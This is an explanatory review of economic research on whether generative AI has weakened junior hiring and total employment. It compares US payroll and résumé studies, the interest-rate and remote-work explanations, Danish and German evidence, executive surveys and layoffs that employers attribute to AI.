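Rost and Stephany conclude that being junior does not by itself make a worker replaceable, and that the kind of work also matters. The experiment supports this and fits the task substitution explanation well. It is weaker evidence against the productivity explanation, because Rost and Stephany assume that AI's productivity gains would reduce demand for juniors regardless of the task. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that novices' advantage is clearest on simple tasks. If so, the productivity explanation also predicts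 that companies will cut back most on juniors who do simple work.

The experiment also varied only the task. No manager had to choose between AI and an experienced employee, so the results can't show whether seniors doing standardised work would be just as replaceable. Managers wanted a human to check AI's work, but the question did not specify whether that person should be senior.

Before the experiment, most of the managers said they expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. Among the rest, more expected AI to reduce hiring than to increase it, for both groups.

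| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Decrease | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level staff | 31.3% | 5.5% |
| Experienced staff | 24.9% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to hire *more* experienced people. The managers' answers instead suggest that hiring will fall for both junior and experienced workers, with experienced workers making up a larger share of hires. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the growth in senior employment in the 41-country study. The German companies were mostly small, with a median of 38 employees, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink studied subsidiaries of multinationals. The managers also described the hiring they expected, not actual employment, and promotions can add senior staff even at a company that hires fewer of them.

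### What would tell the explanations apart

Falling junior employment is consistent with more than one of these explanations, so evidence about what people do at work is more useful, and job advertisements provide some. Wang and colleagues found that the AI exposure of advertised jobs fell from the third quarter of 2023, partly because employers advertised different jobs and partly because they changed the tasks within similar ones. The change in the mix of jobs accounted for about 71% of the fall for senior jobs, while changes to tasks also contributed meaningfully for junior jobs.

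Employers have therefore been changing junior jobs as well as advertising fewer of some kinds. That could mean task substitution, if they only removed the work that AI can do, or seniorisation, if they replaced it with harder work. To tell which, researchers need to look at what employers added. Hosseini and Lichtinger did not find senior tasks moving into junior jobs, which counts against seniorisation. However, Rost and Stephany cite research by Westby and colleagues on software vacancies, which found that employers wanted more experience, problem-solving and communication in the remaining junior roles. Both findings could be right, since an employer can demand a more experienced applicant without offering more senior work. Records of what new recruits do in their first year would be better evidence than advertisements.

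Payroll data give some support to the idea that companies need fewer juniors because AI does their tasks, rather than because it makes each junior more productive. In the November 2025 version of their US study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. If productivity were the main reason, employment should also have fallen where AI helps people work. However, the study compares occupations and groups workers by age. A stronger test would follow juniors with different tasks at the same company and measure their output as well as their number.

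The best evidence that AI complements senior employees would be data on how they spend their time. Chen and Stratton's records of code reviews and calendars are the right kind of data, if researchers can match them to job levels. If AI complements seniors, they should be spending less time supervising juniors and more time checking AI's work, and their numbers should grow most in the teams where that checking takes up the most time. If senior numbers grew just as fast in teams that hardly used AI, company-wide growth would be a better explanation.

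## Is AI the cause of weaker junior hiring?

Since late 2022, employers in several rich countries have given a smaller share of their openings to beginners. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) collected records of 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In each country, the junior share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. They also report that senior hiring rose 5% to 21% above its earlier average in all four countries, so the decline in the junior share was more than a general hiring slump.

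Companies adopted generative AI in the same years, but a lot else changed too. According to Fortune (2026), critics of the AI explanation have blamed higher interest rates, over-hiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. The cause matters to anyone choosing a career, because hiring should recover when borrowing gets cheaper if high interest rates caused the decline, but probably won't if companies hired less because AI does the work.

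### Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known evidence for AI comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. It gave Brynjolfsson and colleagues monthly records of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. The 19% shortfall follows from those two changes:

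1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19.

Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work, such as manual labour and cleaning. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%, so employers still wanted workers in those occupations, but older rather than younger ones.

By a simple comparison, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures can't be compared directly with the 19% because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting each company as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*, add that the company-adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on how they set up the calculation.

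The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. The change has mainly affected people trying to get their first job in the most exposed occupations.

The team's most direct evidence that AI weakened junior hiring is the difference between age groups. They used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to score how far AI does an occupation's tasks outright instead of helping a person with them. They compared occupations one standard deviation apart on this score, roughly the gap between an average occupation and a fairly high-scoring one. The higher-scoring occupation had about 10 points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, 4 points less among 26- to 30-year-olds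 and under 1 point less among over-50s. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell most in the states that use Claude most relative to their labour force. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce either pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their results descriptive, not causal. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly well-paid office jobs, so anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 would also have widened the gap.

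### Companies that adopted AI

Comparing companies that adopted AI with others in the same industry that did not gives better evidence of whether AI is the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger used online résumés to follow 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 companies from 2015 to 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, the 10,433 adopters made up under 4% of the companies but about 16% of the employment.

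Junior employment at adopters and at other companies moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then dropped at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other companies. Slower hiring explains most of the drop. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave, and their promotion rate rose only slightly. Promotions therefore account for little of the fall in junior posts in the United States. The published 41-country figures do not rule out promotions as an explanation.

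The fall in junior hiring began puzzlingly early, in early 2023, when few companies could have handed much work to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over soon, but their data do not allow them to test this. If this is right, AI caused the fall through companies' expectations, and companies that were wrong about AI might start hiring again.

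Raymond and Dillon have the strongest causal evidence because they use the dates of scheduled contract reviews, which influenced when companies bought GitHub Copilot. They studied 5,414 multinationals that employ 38% of US programmers. A year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than one still waiting for its review, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Most companies would have made the same decision whatever their review date, so the effect on companies whose decision did depend on the date must be several times larger. They estimate that these companies cut technical hiring by 29%, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55.

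Almost all the reduction was in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers did not change. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits went into code-heavy roles, and adoption lowered that share to 52%. Raymond and Dillon also checked whether the reviews coincided with budget cuts. Reviews before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, and later ones had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff. A general budget cut should have reduced hiring in both cases.

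In Raymond and Dillon's data, the monthly hiring rate at companies that never adopted Copilot fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7% to 1.8%. They estimate that wider contractions account for at least half of the decline in technical hiring after 2022. At least for programmers, AI is a cause of weaker junior hiring, but not the only one.

### Interest rates and the hiring boom

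In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the decline started too early for AI to explain it. Using 238 million US job postings, they found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out only that November, whereas the US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March. Companies also needed time to adopt ChatGPT. OpenAI launched its business version in August 2023, but almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June.

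They also point out that a narrow age group shrinks quickly whenever hiring slows, so a hiring freeze that applied equally to all ages would look as if it were aimed at the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and move out of the 22-to-25 group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them. That group shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups gain about as many people as they lose.

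Job postings seemed to fit this account. In the most exposed occupations, junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior ones stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing juniors in particular, junior postings should have fallen further. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, just as Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Still, their evidence on timing is hard to dismiss. Frank and colleagues, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), compared the first jobs of successive graduating classes and also found a decline before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT can't have started that decline, although AI could have prolonged or deepened it.

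The Stanford team replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They accept that interest rates affect employment overall, but not that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The August version of their payroll study adjusted for how strongly each occupation had reacted to past changes in interest rates. The gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths narrowed only from 17.9 points to 17.8, partly because many rate-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, have little AI exposure.

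This test may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected consultancies or software companies, because it measures rate sensitivity using changes before 2020 that mainly affected industries producing goods. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested companies instead of industries and found no sign that junior employment at AI adopters reacts differently to unexpected rate changes. This makes it harder to attribute their 9% figure to the Federal Reserve's rate increases.

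Events since then have also weakened the interest-rate explanation. Rates stopped rising and then fell, but the payroll gap kept widening until at least June 2026. Junior and senior postings also no longer seem to move together. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites data from the job site Indeed showing that in May 2026, US entry-level postings were 7.5% lower than a year earlier and senior postings were 14.7% higher. Those figures do not separate jobs by AI exposure, so they do not overturn Iscenko and Curto Millet's result for the earlier period.

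The ageing argument applies to any study of a narrow age group. But it can explain the payroll gap only if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations, and it doesn't explain why that would happen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, the number of young workers depends on new hiring to a similar degree in exposed and less exposed work, so ageing should affect both about equally.

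Over-hiring during the pandemic could also have exaggerated the later fall. In the payroll study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The end of that boom could explain about 13 points of the fall, but not the other 17, which took young workers' relative employment below its 2018–19 level. The fall also isn't confined to the technology companies that hired most freely, since the result is similar without technology companies and without computer occupations.

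### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler think remote work is a better explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Companies hire juniors partly as an investment, which pays off only if the juniors learn. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, and supervising beginners remotely takes more of a senior's time. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais in which software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they worked close to their colleagues.

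In their model, the value of a junior to the company is

V_J = (s + λ × V_S) ÷ (r + λ + δ).

Here s is what the junior earns the company each year after wages and supervision, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, and V_S is the value of a senior. r is the discount rate, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave.

Suppose a senior is worth 100, a junior earns the company 5 a year, λ is 25%, δ is 15% and r is 5%. The junior is then worth about 67. If remote work slows learning so that λ falls to 20%, and extra supervision reduces the yearly gain to 3, the junior is worth 57.5. When recruiting costs are the same for both groups, the junior share of hires is V_J ÷ (V_J + V_S), which falls from 40% to 36.5% even though AI plays no part in the calculation.

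The effects of remote work and AI are hard to tell apart because both affect nearly the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler scored occupations by the share of their job postings that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. The ranking by these scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking by AI exposure, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study based only on AI exposure could therefore be measuring the effect of remote work.

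To separate them, Lambert and Schindler estimated how each score relates to junior hiring, first on its own and then controlling for the other score. The figures are percentage-point changes in the junior share of new hires for each standard deviation of exposure.

| | Alone | With the other included |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
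| Remote work, by company and occupation group | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, by company and occupation group | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When the researchers included both scores together, the remote-work estimate fell by about a sixth and the AI estimate by more than two thirds. They also examined 407 million job postings to see how many required three years' experience or less. In that analysis, the AI estimate changed sign once they included remote work. Finally, they looked at what companies had actually done. Companies that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring and job postings away from beginners by about 1.0 to 1.3 points, compared with companies with similar exposure to both AI and remote work.

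The payroll data do not support the remote-work explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work score, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Young workers also did worse in the more exposed jobs among those that people can't do from home, which include exposed occupations such as bank tellers and receptionists. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as the payroll data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires going to young people.

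The two teams used different data and different definitions of a beginner, and neither has shown that the other is wrong. However, comparing the scores does seem to give remote work an advantage, because the remote-work score records what employers offered, while the AI score estimates what AI could do. A record of behaviour will often predict hiring better than an estimate of potential, even if both matter. Lambert and Schindler tested for this by simulating a world in which only AI reduced junior hiring and adding random errors to the AI score as large as the real differences between occupations. Remote work wrongly appeared to be the cause in under 5% of runs.

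That deals with random errors but not systematic ones. Wang and colleagues found that the AI exposure of advertised jobs changes as employers rewrite them. A fixed score therefore becomes less accurate where employers have reacted most to AI. Remote work may also have prepared companies for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, adjusting for remote work would also remove part of AI's effect. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work but not actual AI adoption, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

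Raymond and Dillon's result avoids this difficulty, because the date of a software contract review should be unrelated to where people work. But it covers only technical staff at large companies. For junior accountants, lawyers or marketing staff, no study separates the effect of AI from that of remote work as clearly.

### Graduates and the national figures

Controlling for education weakens the Stanford result more than controlling for interest rates or remote work does. When the team compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI fell from 18 points to 9. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was within the margin of error of zero.

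This could mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large official national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points there, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with about 13 points in the ADP records. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services they show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. The Stanford result is therefore a better guide for someone starting out in an office-based private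 industry than for young workers in general.

Unemployment figures are mixed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Emanuel and her colleagues, cited by Lambert and Schindler, attribute 64% of the increase in unemployment among young graduates since 2019 to remote work. But Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise among recent US graduates, according to Rost and Stephany. Graduate unemployment can rise without a relative rise if it also rises for other people. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant isn't unemployed, but the payroll study would still record a loss in an exposed occupation and a gain in a less exposed one.

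Young people without degrees have also struggled to find work. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, Ozimek and Goldschlag checked whether this group's low employment rate just reflected more of them going to college. Excluding everyone still in education made them look slightly worse off relative to graduates. Since young non-graduates' jobs tend to be less exposed to AI, something broader is probably also holding back young workers. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also attribute most of young people's difficulties to a cooling economy and a long-standing skills mismatch.

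Evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. Rost and Stephany describe a German study by Arntz and colleagues that found a negative link between AI exposure and the employment of 20- to 29-year-olds. The link was not statistically significant after accounting for remote work and the recession, which Arntz and colleagues consider the main cause. Ando and colleagues found that job postings in exposed occupations across 110 economies fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

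### What each study counts

Some of these results only appear to conflict, because the researchers counted different people and different outcomes.

| Study | Beginners | Outcome | Measure of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Aged 22 to 25 | Employment | Exposure | 19% below less exposed peers |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | In junior posts | Employment | Adoption | About 9% lower after six quarters |
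| Raymond and Dillon | Junior software engineers | Hiring | Adoption | Roughly 40% lower after a year |
| Lambert and Schindler | In junior posts | Share of new hires | Exposure | Small once remote work is included |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Junior vacancies | Job postings | Exposure | Junior and senior fell in parallel |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | In junior posts | Employment | Adoption | 3% lower |

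Employment by age and employment by job level can diverge greatly when experienced people apply for junior posts. *The Capability Transfer* cites Indeed figures for May 2026 in which people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs. If a company fills ten trainee posts with 35-year-olds instead of 23-year-olds, its junior employment stays the same, but the age-based Stanford measure loses ten jobs. Junior posts could therefore fall by 3% while jobs for young people fall much more.

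Studies of AI exposure and studies of AI adoption can give different results when companies cut hiring before they adopt AI. Suppose an accountancy firm stops recruiting trainees because it plans to buy AI next year. Its cuts are part of the decline in exposed occupations, but a study of adoption would place the firm in the comparison group because it does not use AI yet, and this makes the effect of AI look smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the weaknesses of adoption studies, citing Chandar and Klein Teeselink.

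### Could other causes produce the 41-country result?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared affiliates of AI adopters with similar affiliates of other multinationals. That rules out some rival explanations better than others.

Interest rates are a poor explanation for the weaker junior hiring. Two subsidiaries in Brazil face the same local rates, so the effect largely cancels out when they are compared. Rates in the parent company's home country could still matter if adopters relied more on borrowed money than non-adopters did. But a parent short of cash would normally hold back hiring at every level, whereas the adopters' subsidiaries gained senior staff and possibly staff overall.

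Remote work is harder to rule out, because a parent company can pass on its remote-work policy to a subsidiary along with its AI tools. It would also shift employment away from juniors, as in the 41-country study, but the effect that Lambert and Schindler found looks too small. Suppose an affiliate with 1,000 staff hires 200 people a year. If the junior share of its hires drops by 1.3 points, it hires 2.6 fewer juniors a year, or about eight over three years. That lowers the junior share of its staff by at most 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 points in the 41-country study, and even this assumes that every adopter had gone remote and no comparison company had. However, Lambert and Schindler counted a company as remote if it had advertised even one remote job, so the drop in junior hiring may have been larger at fully remote companies.

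Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 could produce the whole pattern. Suppose two affiliates each have 300 juniors and 700 seniors in 2022, and 30 of the juniors at the future AI adopter are extra recruits from the boom. Over the next three years, the adopter promotes those 30 and doesn't replace them, so it ends up with 270 juniors and 730 seniors. If the other affiliate hasn't changed, the adopter has 10% fewer juniors and about 4% more seniors, even if AI had no effect. Raymond and Dillon's early adopters had been hiring faster before Copilot existed. However, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters had moved in parallel with that at other companies until the end of 2022. In the 41-country data, such a boom should appear as faster junior growth at the adopters' affiliates before they took up AI.

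The rise in senior staff needs an even more careful check. At the US companies that Hosseini and Lichtinger identified as AI adopters, senior employment had been growing faster than at other companies since 2015, and that trend did not change after 2022. If the affiliates in the 41-country study were on a similar path, part of their 6.7% rise in senior staff would have happened without AI. A sound instrument would remove that part. Without one, the senior estimate could be the most misleading of the main results, even if it is the most precise.

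## Is AI eliminating jobs overall?

Economists have so far found no sign that AI has reduced total employment in the United States, Germany or Denmark. The 41-country study can't show whether AI has reduced it elsewhere, because Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared companies with one another, and a company can grow while the economy around it doesn't. Some headlines still treated the study as good news about jobs.

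### When one company's growth is another's loss

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand* finds a modest job gain at adopters' affiliates relative to similar affiliates. An adopter might grow by selling something new or cheaper to people who would not otherwise have bought it, or by taking customers from a competitor, which then needs fewer staff.

Suppose two companies share a market. Each employs 1,000 people and sells 10,000 units a year, or ten per worker. One of them adopts AI, and its workers now produce eleven units each. It cuts its price and its sales rise to 11,550 units, so it now needs 1,050 workers. The effect on its rival depends on where the extra 1,550 sales come from.

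| | Total units sold | Adopter's staff | Rival's staff | All staff | Adopter's growth relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
| All the extra sales come from the rival | 20,000 | 1,050 | 845 | 1,895 | 20.5 points |
| About a third come from the rival | 21,050 | 1,050 | 950 | 2,000 | 10 points |
| None come from the rival | 21,550 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 2,050 | 5 points |

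The adopter adds 50 jobs in every case, while total employment falls by 105, stays flat or rises by 50. The last column shows what a researcher would find by comparing the two companies. The apparent gain is largest in the case where the most jobs disappear, because the rival's losses widen the gap between the companies. A larger estimate for adopters would therefore not necessarily be better news for workers.

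Adopters can also take staff from rivals. This matters for the 6.7% rise in senior employees that Business Standard reported, because experience takes years to gain and a country can't quickly produce many more senior workers. An adopter has to promote its extra seniors, recruit them from other employers or hire them from among the unemployed. If it hires 50 engineers from a competitor that can't replace them, it grows and the competitor shrinks, but total employment doesn't rise.

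The size of this distortion in the 41-country estimate depends on which companies the adopters' affiliates compete with. If they compete with the comparison affiliates, the estimate is too high. If they mostly take business from local companies outside the comparison, the estimate for affiliates could be right, but it leaves out the jobs those local companies lost. It also leaves out jobs gained when customers who pay less for one product spend more on others, and when growing companies buy more from their suppliers.

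Job totals for whole industries avoid part of the problem, since a job that moves between two companies in the same industry leaves the total unchanged. Jessen and co-authors compared industries in Europe and the United States in a discussion paper for the German labour institute IZA. They found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, but found no clear link between AI adoption and employment. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and industry totals can't show whether jobs moved between industries.

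### Danish adopters fell behind

On 16 September 2026, five days before the 41-country paper came out, Bonin and colleagues at Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, published a much less encouraging result. By late 2025, employment at companies that had started using AI in 2023 was about 11% lower than expected, relative to comparable companies that did not use it.

In 2022, the EU's statistics office dropped the questions about AI from the survey of companies' technology use that EU countries share. Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so Bonin and colleagues could identify the companies that first reported using AI in 2023. They then followed those companies month by month in a register of every wage payment in Denmark.

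Adopters were larger than other companies from the start, so comparing headcounts directly would have been misleading. Instead, the team used each company's employment in 2021 and 2022 to estimate the path it was already on, and measured how far it later departed from that path. The result is

gap = (adopters' departure from their own path) − (non-adopters' departure from theirs).

The comparison is within detailed industries and within the same month. The gap opened in 2023 and widened fairly steadily, to about 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025.

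Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff account for the entire gap. Their headcount ended up roughly 15% below where their earlier growth would have taken it, but that need not mean dismissals. A company with 50 employees that had been growing by 5% a year would be expected to have about 58 three years later, and 15% fewer is 49, one fewer than it started with.

Bonin and colleagues found that adopters fell behind by hiring less, not by losing more existing staff. The number of employees with less than two years at the company dropped about 24% below its path. Employment fell furthest below its path among young, university-educated workers. Employment in AI-exposed occupations was 25% below its path, compared with 7% in other occupations, and wages did not change.

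The 41-country study does not claim that AI caused any of this. A company that decides to run with fewer people may buy AI as part of that plan, and might have hired less even without it. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them, so higher productivity may not be the main reason they held back on hiring.

The estimated paths may be another weakness, because they predict three years from only two years of data, both from the recovery after the pandemic. If small companies that later adopted AI had been growing unusually fast, their growth would probably have slowed anyway, producing a steadily widening shortfall like the one observed. The two groups followed their paths almost identically before 2023, but this provides only limited reassurance because the researchers had fitted the paths to those same years.

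*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an earlier Danish study, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records through December 2024. It found no effect on earnings or hours, either for workers who used chatbots or for the companies that adopted them. The results for workers are easy to reconcile with the central bank's study, since a company that hires fewer newcomers may leave its existing employees' pay and hours unchanged. The results for companies are harder to reconcile because, although the central bank's data run for about another year, its gap had already reached about 6% after two years.

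### Could company size explain the difference?

Employment at Danish adopters with 100 or more staff stayed on its earlier path. Chandar and Klein Teeselink studied parts of multinationals, which belong to large companies even where the local office is small. The results are similar, with flat employment in one study and uncertain, modest growth in the other. One hypothesis is therefore that AI leads small companies to hire less while large ones keep their headcount or grow.

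Several things could explain such a difference. A 20-person company that uses AI instead of replacing a departing bookkeeper cuts its staff by 5% with one decision. It may also serve only one town or a handful of clients, so it can't easily sell more even if it works faster. A multinational can offer a cheaper or better product in dozens of countries, and it can afford to hire people to build AI into its operations.

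Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. Large Danish employers that adopted AI moved employment away from AI-exposed occupations without changing the trend in their total employment, whereas in the 41-country study, senior employment moved toward those occupations. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a four-country survey, found that executives at large companies expect greater job losses from AI than executives at small companies do.

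The two teams also identified adopters differently. The Danish team counted any company that reported using AI in a survey, even if its staff might only have used a chatbot to write emails. The 41-country study counted companies that had advertised a job involving generative AI, so they were already recruiting. That difference alone could make adopters appear to be growing in one study and holding back in the other.

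Researchers could test the hypothesis by splitting the 41-country results by the size of the affiliate and its parent company. If size is the explanation, growth should weaken or disappear among smaller companies. They could also use the Danish survey to identify adopters in the 41-country data. If the growth then vanished even for large companies, the way of identifying adopters would be the better explanation.

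### Effects on national employment

Bonin and colleagues found that the employment shortfall at Danish companies that adopted AI was too small to show up across the economy, because the companies that fell behind employ too few people. Industries with high AI exposure lost employment, but only about a quarter of the loss came from adopters doing worse than other companies in their industry. The rest arose because those industries contained more companies that were shrinking anyway, so industry figures alone can overstate AI's effect.

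The effect could grow as more companies adopt AI. The share of surveyed Danish companies using it rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. If small companies with 5% of a country's workers adopted AI and ended up with 15% fewer workers than they otherwise would have had, total employment would be 0.75% lower, assuming nobody else hired those workers. If those companies had 20% of the country's workers, it would be 3% lower. The 5% and 20% figures are only illustrations, and later adopters may behave differently from the first ones.

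Elsewhere in Europe, a European Central Bank study compared companies that use AI with those that don't, accounting for size, age, profitability and expected investment. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports that about 60% of companies with fewer than ten workers and almost 90% of those with at least 250 already used AI. If AI made small companies everywhere hold back on hiring as much as the Danish ones did, an effect should be starting to show in Europe.

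The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, launched an indicator in November to detect AI's effects on employment early. It tracks employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations (ifo Institut, *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern*, 2026). Employment of young people starting their careers is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment is stable. "We see no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI," ifo's president, Clemens Fuest, said in the English summary of *AI and the Labor Market* (2026).

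The research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency (IAB) had found something similar a month earlier. Its *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) reports that full-time employment has grown faster since 2022 in occupations highly affected by AI than in less affected ones. The difference was almost 6 percentage points for people in their thirties and about 5 points for those aged 40 to 64. For people in their twenties, growth was 1.2 points slower in the highly affected occupations, but that difference was not statistically significant. Comparing occupations can't show how many jobs Germany would have had without AI, but these results are hard to reconcile with AI eliminating office work in general.

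US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and has been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This is consistent with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found no widespread displacement in US payroll records. However, the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, dealt with part of that problem. They looked at June, July and August 2026, since graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer, and found no spike compared with earlier summers. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

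### What executives expect

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the companies used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their company over the previous three years.

They expected AI to reduce employment at their companies by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, or seven jobs at a company with 1,000 employees. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that this would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028.

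The executives also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. The three forecasts fit together, because

employment growth ≈ output growth − productivity growth.

That gives about −0.6%, close to the −0.7% the executives predicted. In terms of the two-company example, they expect to sell more, but not enough to keep everyone busy.

Adding up executives' forecasts doesn't produce a reliable forecast for the economy. Executives know little about jobs at companies that don't exist yet, or about where the people they no longer need will go. If several executives expect to win the same customers, their output forecasts can't all come true.

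Executives may not be good at predicting their own staffing either. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, compare two annual surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in the next, 14% said it had. The respondents may not have been the same people, but the gap suggests that companies find it harder to replace staff with AI than they expect. The executives in the four-country survey, however, answered before most of the AI systems of 2026 existed, so they may have underestimated AI's effect on their staffing.

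### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that employers announce each month and the reasons they give. In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up from 43,994 in October and the highest for any November since 2022.

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November 2026, or 28% of that month's total, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was more than 16 times as many as in October. From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The total since Challenger began tracking AI separately in 2023 is 214,218.

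The cuts blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026 come to less than 0.1% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. Inland News Today reports that announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% from the same period of 2025. AI was blamed for 21% of the cuts this year, so the total must have been about 680,000, down from roughly 1.15 million. Cuts for all other reasons therefore fell by about half, while those blamed on AI more than doubled. AI's share rose partly because employers had less need to cut jobs for other reasons.

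An employer's explanation is weak evidence of what caused a layoff. A chief executive who cuts staff because of falling sales can make the company look better by attributing the cuts to AI, since investors tend to prefer an efficiency plan to falling sales. Others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a public backlash. Many layoffs also have several causes, so listing one main reason leaves out the others. A retailer, for example, might close an office because demand is weak, interest rates are high and software can now handle part of the work.

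The monthly figures also swing too sharply to reflect changes in AI's ability to replace people. A few large announcements can account for a 16-fold jump like the one between October and November, and they may cover several years. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its supply chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. A count of announcements can't show whether or when those jobs will disappear.

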